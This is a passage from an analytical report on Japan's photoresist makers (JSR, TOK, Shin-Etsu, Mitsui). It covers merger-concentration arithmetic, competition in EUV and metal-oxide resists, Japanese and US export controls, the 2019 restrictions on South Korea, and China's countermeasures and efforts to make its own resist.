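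Nomura's shares for ArF resist in 2023 were 39% for JSR and 37% for Shin-Etsu. A merger between them would have had this effect:

| | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| JSR and Shin-Etsu as separate companies | 39² + 37² | 2,890 |
| JSR and Shin-Etsu merged | 76² | 5,776 |
| Rise in the index | 2 × 39 × 37 | 2,886 |

The other makers would add a little to both totals but would not affect the rise. The Japan Fair Trade Commission's merger guidelines treat a horizontal merger as normally harmless if it meets any of three conditions:

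- The index after the merger is 1,500 or less.
- The index is above 1,500 but no more than 2,500, and the merger raises it by 250 or less.
- The index is above 2,500, and the merger raises it by 150 or less.

A merger of JSR and Shin-Etsu would exceed the 150-point limit by a factor of about nineteen. The commission would not automatically ban it, but would go on to examine factors such as imports, likely new competitors and customers' bargaining power.

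TOK would have the same difficulty. If it holds 25% of the whole resist market, as Tamiya reported, a partner with more than 5% would push the rise above 250 points, since 2 × 25 × 5 = 250. Chiang and Hsiao report in *Japan's JIC successfully acquires JSR with delisting expected by summer* that Nomura put JSR's share at 27% and called TOK a close competitor. The commission might also look at EUV resist separately, because a factory cannot use ArF resist in its place. The two companies' combined share of EUV resist could well be higher.

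Murashige likewise expected the commission's approach to make a merger between JSR and another resist maker difficult. The commission does approve some horizontal mergers of Japanese chemical businesses. Mitsui Chemicals said that in April 2026 the commission cleared a plan to move Sumitomo Chemical's polypropylene business and one of its polyethylene businesses into Prime Polymer, Mitsui's joint venture with Idemitsu Kosan. But many foreign companies also make these bulk plastics, so the decision is weak evidence of how the commission would treat a merger of resist makers.

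A buyer that sells no resist has no share of that market, so its purchase of JSR would not raise the index for resist. The commission can still object to an adjacent merger on other grounds. For example, it might worry that Mitsui, the leading maker of pellicles, would refuse to sell JSR's resists to factories that bought pellicles elsewhere. Mitsui has announced plans to sell the products together, but no plans to refuse to sell them separately.

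### What the resist makers want

TOK, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm do not appear to have said publicly whether they would join a merger. *Japan chip materials maker JSR seeks to scale up after $6bn takeover* (Fujiu and Nagao, Nikkei, 2024) reported that JSR's effort to reshape the industry had met both support and resistance, but it is unclear who resisted.

Fujifilm may have been interested in buying JSR, which would have been a horizontal merger. A 2026 Reuters report named Fujifilm and Mitsubishi Chemical as potential buyers, according to AllMind's *Exclusive-Japan state-backed fund considering sale of chipmaking materials maker JSR, sources say*. JSR's management was still discussing a return to the stock market two months before the sale to Mitsui, as Hori told 横山 (2026) in *〈業績V字回復〉上場廃止から2年､JSR社長が明かす｢業界再編への本音｣と｢最先端レジストへの自信｣*.

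TOK has had little financial reason to seek a partner. Its sales rose from ¥175.4 billion in 2022 to ¥237 billion in 2025, and its net profit from ¥19.7 billion to ¥33.3 billion, according to its annual securities report. Both fell in 2023, sales by about 7.5% and net profit by about a third, to ¥12.7 billion. TOK expects another record profit in 2026 and should reach the targets of its medium-term plan a year early, according to FACTA. Its market value passed ¥1 trillion for the first time in February 2026.

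TOK is also paying for large projects on its own. TrendForce reports that its planned ¥20 billion resist plant in South Korea will start operating in 2030, supply resist for chip packaging and triple or quadruple TOK's capacity in the country. A separate ¥12 billion plant there will make high-purity chemicals. Its cost is close to the 101 billion won that Cheng gave for the Pyeongtaek plant, so the two may be the same plant.

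TOK's record is good evidence against the claim that a Japanese resist maker must merge to survive, but it cannot prove that TOK would have done worse as part of a larger company. Demand for AI chips has lifted the whole industry, and JSR's chip-materials business also made record profits under very different ownership. TOK's sales also include products other than resist. Because TOK is one of the two largest resist makers, its success is weak evidence of whether a smaller one can keep paying for research in EUV resist.

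### Adjacent mergers

Resonac made the best-known case for an adjacent merger. Its chief executive, Hidehito Takahashi, told The Japan Times (2024) that Resonac was "the most logical partner for JSR", though he expected a deal to be expensive. He had already led one big merger in the industry, the 2020 purchase of Hitachi Chemical by the smaller Showa Denko, which created Resonac. By February 2025 Resonac was studying how it might structure an acquisition. Takahashi told The Japan Times that Resonac was very strong in many chip chemicals but had none for lithography, the step that uses resist. He thought it needed a lithography chemical to become a Japanese specialty chemicals company with a substantial global presence.

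That explains the potential benefit to Resonac more clearly than the benefit to JSR. But the two companies did complement each other in materials for packaging finished chips. Resonac is a leading maker of these, and JSR had told its shareholders that its own market share was low.

Mitsui's reasoning is similar. Only three of its electronics products have annual sales above ¥10 billion, according to 日本時事新聞. Besides selling its pellicles with JSR's resists, Mitsui wants to offer JSR's thick-film resists alongside its protective tape for later stages of production.

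Mitsui hopes to gain ¥40 billion a year, half from extra sales and half from cost cuts. The sales gains look less certain. A factory chooses a resist for how well it works in a particular process, and a better offer on pellicles is unlikely to change that choice. Joint selling could still help where JSR's salespeople already know the engineers who choose pellicles. Mitsui has more control over costs, but it can't save much on duplicated resist research because it doesn't do any. The deal would therefore do little to reduce the redundant spending that Johnson complained about.

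Mitsui also needs much more than these gains to meet its targets. In the year to March 2026, its electronics division made a core operating profit of ¥36.9 billion and the JSR business that includes chip materials made ¥63.2 billion, for a total of about ¥100 billion. Mitsui wants at least ¥190 billion from the enlarged division by the year to March 2036. Even if all ¥40 billion of the gains went to that division, they would cover less than half of the increase. The rest would have to come mainly from growth, much of which JSR might have achieved under any owner.

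### What Mitsui's ownership changes for TOK

The magazine FACTA describes the choice of Mitsui as a relief for TOK. This makes sense, because a sale to Fujifilm would have combined two of TOK's competitors. Mitsui adds nothing to JSR's share of the resist market, and its debts make it unlikely to buy another resist maker for years.

JSR may still become a stronger competitor. Mitsui intends to reserve ¥200 billion a year for investment across the group before using spare cash to repay debt, according to 日本時事新聞. But JSR will have to compete with Mitsui's other businesses for that money. JSR is also moving closer to its customers by building its first resist plant in Taiwan, near TSMC. Its rivals built plants in Taiwan years ago, according to Tom's Hardware.

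The larger threat to TOK is JSR's metal-oxide resist. In the usual polymer resist, EUV light releases acid, which breaks bonds in the polymer. The acid can form some distance from where the light landed, which blurs the pattern. Metal-oxide resist contains a metal such as tin or hafnium that absorbs EUV light well. The exposed areas harden close to where the light lands, so the pattern is sharper. The hardened resist withstands etching better.

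Metal oxide resist has drawbacks. Any metal left on the wafer can cause defects, and the liquids that develop and clean JSR's version can make very fine patterns collapse. Many chipmakers would also rather keep the polymer resists they know, according to Murashige. They might switch to metal oxide only for the finest layers, in which case TOK would lose some of its most advanced business but keep the rest.

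Mitsui says JSR is the only company able to supply both polymer and metal-oxide EUV resists. As the buyer, Mitsui has an interest in saying so, and TOK may still be developing its own metal-oxide resist. JSR's South Korean plant for metal-oxide resists is due to start production by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce. The Japanese chemical company Adeka is investing ¥3.2 billion to make the metal compounds used in these resists and plans to start production in or after April 2028. If Adeka sells the compounds to several resist makers, JSR's rivals will find it easier to make metal-oxide resists.

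If TOK and JSR had merged, the combined company would have owned both metal-oxide and polymer resist technology, but would have had less reason to promote a metal-oxide resist that took sales from its polymer resists. Because they are separate, JSR can try to win TOK's customers with metal oxide while TOK tries to keep them by improving its polymers. Both also compete with Lam's vapour-deposited resist, developed with imec and the Dutch lithography company ASML. Lam's process uses less resist than liquid coating does. Its raw materials come from Entegris and from Gelest, an American subsidiary of Mitsubishi Chemical.

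## Export controls and Japan's alignment with the United States

TOK and JSR, whoever owns them, need METI's permission to export some of their resist. METI controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which also lets ministers screen foreign investors. The official purpose of the controls is to keep goods and technology out of foreign weapons programmes, not to secure Japan's own supply or keep other countries dependent on Japan. In 2023 Japan also used them to join the United States in limiting China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment. That change did not add resist to the list of controlled goods. EUV resist already needed a licence, and ArF resist still does not normally need one.

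### List controls and catch-all controls

Under Japan's list controls, an exporter needs a licence from METI for any product whose specification matches an entry on the government's list. Catch-all controls apply to unlisted products, based on who is buying them or what the buyer may do with them. According to the export-control body CISTEC, list controls cover every destination, while catch-all controls exempt the countries in Appended Table 3 of Japan's export order. The table includes close partners such as the United States but not China.

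Catch-all controls require an exporter to apply for a licence if it learns that its goods may help to make weapons, or if METI tells it to apply. On 9 October 2025 METI revised the rules on conventional weapons and added measures against buyers who obtain goods through the exempt countries, as CISTEC explained when the draft came out.

The same control list can apply to every country and still restrict exports to one much more than to others, because licensing depends on the destination. For trusted destinations, METI grants bulk licences that cover repeated shipments, so exporters don't have to apply for each sale. For others, it requires an individual licence and can examine each buyer before anything leaves Japan.

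### The 23 items

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The rules required American exporters to get a licence to supply almost anything to a Chinese factory that they knew was making chips beyond certain thresholds, such as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below.

If the United States acted alone, Chinese factories could turn to Japanese and Dutch equipment. *日本の新たな半導体輸出規制改正の概要とその影響*, by the lawyers Nakagawa and Zhang (2023), reports that the United States therefore asked Japan and the Netherlands for similar restrictions. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. METI released a draft rule on 31 March and the final version on 23 May, which took effect on 23 July.

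The rule added 23 types of equipment to Japan's list: eleven for depositing thin films, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. According to METI's summary, the aim was to prevent military use, and METI had considered other countries' latest controls on chipmaking equipment. The summary names no country. METI's minister said the controls would cover exports to all regions, according to CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023).

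The licensing procedure suggests much more clearly that China is the target. Exporters can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but need individual permission for China, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). This is not a ban, since METI can approve a Chinese order, but the buyer has to plan for a possible refusal or delay.

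CISTEC supported the rule but was "somewhat puzzled" by METI's public explanation. It had understood the measure as cooperation among like-minded countries, which a METI advisory council had recommended in 2021, and it asked METI to say so. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) linked the changes more directly to talks with the United States and the Netherlands on further restricting exports to China.

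### How closely Japan follows the United States

Japan's export controls are closely aligned with those of the United States on advanced equipment, where both countries largely require permission for the same sales. They are less aligned on nearly everything else a Chinese chip factory needs.

| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Products on the list, plus unlisted products that may help to make weapons | Products on the list, plus almost any American product for an advanced chip factory in China |
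| Destinations | All, with easier licensing for 42 countries and regions | China and certain other countries, by name or group |
| Foreign-made goods | Mainly goods leaving Japan | Also some goods made abroad with American technology or parts |
| Staff who service machines | Licence needed to pass on controlled technology | Licence needed for Americans who support advanced chip production in China, even if no American goods are involved |

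CISTEC preferred Japan's approach because exporters can look up a specification more easily than they can investigate a customer's factory. The drawback is that an unlisted Japanese product can reach a factory that American suppliers need a licence to supply.

Japan has moved closer to the United States on equipment controls since 2023. In September 2024 it changed the specifications for seven of its equipment entries, and METI said the aim was a "level playing field" with other countries' controls. Japan also added quantum computers and the technology for making the newest type of transistor to its control list. More additions followed on 28 May 2025, and METI again described them as international coordination.

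Some of these additions go beyond the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty countries agree on common control lists. Wassenaar works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new entry. In April 2024, METI's advisory council recommended that Japan act first with its allies in such cases, according to CISTEC.

Japan also gains from staying aligned with the United States. In December 2024 the United States extended its licensing requirements to more chipmaking equipment made abroad, but exempted equipment exported from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries. If Japan lost that exemption, its equipment makers might need permission from Washington as well as from METI. TOK doesn't benefit directly because the exemption is for equipment.

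### Which resists need a licence

Japan's list takes its entry on resists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, where the entry is numbered 3.C.2. The 2021 version of MITI's *Ministerial Order Specifying Goods and Technologies* (1991), issued by METI's predecessor, covers two ranges of wavelength:

- positive resists optimised for light of at least 15 but less than 193 nanometres
- any resists optimised for light of more than 1 but less than 15 nanometres.

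With a positive resist, the developer washes away the parts exposed to light. Chip factories commonly use both positive and negative resists.

| Resist | Wavelength (nanometres) | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| i-line, for older chips | 365 | No |
| KrF, for older and mid-range layers | 248 | No |
| ArF | 193 | No |
| EUV, both polymer and metal-oxide | 13.5 | Yes |

The entry does not cover ArF resist, which is exposed at 193 nanometres, because it applies only to resists for shorter wavelengths. It does cover metal-oxide resist, a negative resist whose exposed areas harden and stay on the wafer, because the range for EUV is not limited to positive resists. It also covers wafers coated with a listed resist, so an exporter cannot avoid the control by applying the resist in Japan.

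EUV resist was therefore on the list before the 2023 rule. Resist does not appear in METI's summaries of the 2023 and 2024 changes or in CISTEC's item-by-item account of the changes published in November 2025. CISTEC read the closest entry in the 2023 rule as covering machines that coat, bake and develop EUV resist.

Base's *ECCN 3C002* shows that the American list has the same two wavelength ranges as Japan's. Base's *ECCN 3C992* shows that positive resists for 193 to 370 nanometres are in a separate entry with only anti-terrorism controls, and these do not normally require a licence for China. ArF resist made in the United States does need an American licence if the exporter knows it is going to an advanced Chinese factory, but the same resist made in Japan needs no Japanese licence unless there is a link to weapons.

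### Two shipments to a Chinese factory

If a Chinese chipmaker orders ArF resist, TOK first checks the specification and finds that the list does not cover 193 nanometres. It then turns to the catch-all rules, which apply to exports to China, and considers who the buyer is and what it will make. TOK can ship without a licence if nothing suggests weapons and METI has not told it to apply for one. These rules do not require a licence solely because the buyer makes advanced chips.

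TOK needs a licence to export EUV resist, even if the buyer makes chips only for phones. METI can ask about the factory, the purpose and the risk of resale. It can then approve the order, attach conditions or refuse.

In practice the licence for EUV resist matters little while Chinese factories have no EUV machines to use it in. The controls on machines probably affect TOK's sales in China more than the controls on resist do. Japan's older lithography entry, which CISTEC (2026) reproduces, covers any machine with a light source below 193 nanometres. It also covers a machine with a longer wavelength if this value is 45 or less:

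wavelength in nanometres × 0.35 ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. The best ArF machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer, have a numerical aperture of about 1.35. This gives them a value of 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50, so the older entry did not cover them. One of the 2023 additions targeted these machines.

A factory that cannot buy an EUV machine will not buy EUV resist either. But it can print its finest layers by exposing them several times with ArF light, and each exposure needs a fresh coat of resist. The Taiwanese outlet I-Media (2026) reports in *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* that Chinese makers produce 7-nanometre chips this way. The equipment controls could thus have lost TOK some Chinese customers and led others to use more ArF resist per wafer.

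Any loss has been too small to spoil TOK's results. In November 2026 the company raised its profit forecast for the second time that year, according to FACTA. But strong demand for AI chips elsewhere may have hidden weaker sales in China. A sudden halt in ArF shipments would also be much harder for TOK to absorb than the controls so far.

### What happened when Japan restricted resist to South Korea

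Japan has already tightened its licensing of resist exports to one major customer, South Korea. In July 2019 it stopped allowing bulk licences for shipments there of resist, hydrogen fluoride (which factories use for etching and cleaning) and fluorinated polyimide (used in displays), so exporters had to apply for each contract. In August Japan also took South Korea off the list of countries exempt from catch-all controls.

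The restriction covered only resists already on the control list, which in practice meant mainly EUV resist. Samsung was then starting to use EUV machines. The much larger trade in ArF and KrF resists continued.

Japan described the change as a matter of proper export control. It told reporters that it would neither retract the change nor negotiate over it, according to the Associated Press article *Japan says it won’t talk or retract export rules on S. Korea* (2019). South Korea saw the change as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

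I-Media writes that Samsung, SK hynix and LG used up their stocks within three months, but South Korea's chip factories did not shut down. METI approved a first shipment of resist in August 2019 and eased licensing for it that December. The controls affected hydrogen fluoride more, and South Korean imports of it from Japan fell steeply as local companies supplied more of it.

Buyers nevertheless treated the episode as a warning. Samsung sought EUV resist from a JSR joint venture in Belgium. South Korea's government funded domestic materials, and the American company DuPont agreed in January 2020 to make EUV resist in the country. The South Korean company Dongjin Semichem later developed an EUV resist. TOK responded by making EUV resist at its existing plant in Incheon, which kept the customer but moved production out of Japan. It has since added the Pyeongtaek plant, though by then it had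 other good reasons to be near Samsung and SK hynix.

Japan lifted the restrictions on the three materials in March 2023, after a new South Korean government proposed to compensate the labourers through a Korean foundation. South Korea dropped its complaint at the World Trade Organization. On 21 July, Japan restored South Korea to the list of countries exempt from catch-all controls, according to Nagasaki University's *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023). The rule on the 23 items took effect two days later.

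South Korea's change of government in 2022 explains this outcome at least as well as the restrictions do. Japan also remained dominant in resist, and South Korea still bought most of its supply from Japanese companies. This suggests that a short and loosely applied restriction does limited damage to an exporter whose product is hard to replace. A longer or complete halt might have done more damage to both sides.

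### China's countermeasures

Relations between Japan and China worsened in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. China responded with trade measures of its own:

- In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and opened an investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used in chipmaking, according to DW (2026).
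- In February it added dozens of Japanese companies and institutions to its control and watch lists, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *China Tightens Export Controls on Japanese Firms*.
- In June it barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese entities and put 20 more on a watch list, according to 闫 (2026), in *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities*.
- In September it began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane to pay deposits of up to 99.2%, according to Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*.

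China has stalled exports of several critical minerals to Japan, mainly those used by the defence industry, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. Japan protested against the measures.

The dichlorosilane case is the closest to TOK's business. Citing dumping, China imposed provisional deposits that affect TOK's rival Shin-Etsu, even though Japan leads in the purest grades. China could bring a similar case against Japanese resist for older chips once Chinese resist makers can supply enough. It has much less reason to make ArF resist more expensive while Chinese chip factories depend on imports.

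### Reports of a halt in shipments

Rumours that Japan had stopped selling photoresist to China began around 18 November 2025. Asia Times reported that the first versions named Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical, but it found no announcement of a halt from Japan's government or the main suppliers. Canon and Nikon were odd choices, since they make lithography machines and are not among the main resist makers. Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* then presented the halt as real.

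According to a second rumour, which spread in late June 2026, TOK, JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm had stopped taking Chinese orders and withdrawn their technical staff. I-Media traced the story to social media accounts and found no confirmation from the companies or from Chinese state media. Japan is not known to have officially confirmed or denied either rumour.

Chinese customs data count against the first rumour. China imported about 21,100 tonnes of resist from Japan between January and May 2026, slightly more than in the same months of 2025, according to I-Media. That rules out a complete halt over the winter, but the figures end before the second rumour began. They also measure weight, so imports of cheap resists for older chips could hide a fall in imports of ArF resist.

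I-Media says new Chinese orders for ArF resist dropped almost to zero, but gives no figures. It also reports that Japan added ArF and EUV resists to its control list in November 2025 and lengthened reviews from 30 to 90 days. Its account of the legal change is almost certainly wrong, because EUV resist was already on the list and CISTEC found no change to the resist entry. Japanese companies could still be checking Chinese buyers more slowly, which would cause delays without any change in the law.

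### Resist as leverage

Photoresist may give Japan influence over China because China can make little of its own. China met only about 5% of its demand for KrF resist and relied almost entirely on Japanese suppliers for ArF resist, according to figures from Taiwan's Commercial Times cited by TrendForce (2025). Resist usually keeps for less than a year, so a factory cannot rely on stockpiles during a long dispute, and switching suppliers is slow.

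Japan's current export rules are badly suited to using this influence. They control EUV resist, which Chinese factories have no machines to use, but let companies export ArF resist, which those factories need most, without a licence. To restrict ArF resist, METI would have to add it to the control list or link particular buyers to weapons. Adding it would go beyond the Wassenaar entry and would be hard to present as routine. China could respond by withholding more minerals.

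China is already developing substitutes for Japanese resist. The usual objection to a restriction is that it would push China to do this, as South Korea began to do after 2019. I-Media reports that domestic makers now supply more than 60% of China's g-line and i-line resist, which is used for the oldest processes, up from nothing in 2015. Their share of KrF resist is still below 5%, but three companies are in steady production and have signed long-term contracts with chip factories. One of them, Beijing Kempur, also makes some of its own ingredients.

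The Chinese state is paying for much of this. Resist is a small market with high research costs, which puts off private investors, but China's third national chip fund has 344 billion yuan and favours equipment and materials. Shanghai and other places refund at least 10% of what factories spend on domestic resist, and officials consider the share of domestic materials when they approve chip projects. EUV resist will be harder to develop, because Chinese makers have no EUV machines to test it on.

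A Japanese ban on ArF resist would strengthen China's efforts to develop its own resists by forcing Chinese factories to try local products. At present, a factory that can buy a proven resist from TOK has good reason not to risk its output on a new one, whatever the subsidy. But Chinese makers gained their share of the market for older resists while Japan was still selling freely, so Japan cannot preserve China's dependence just by continuing to sell.
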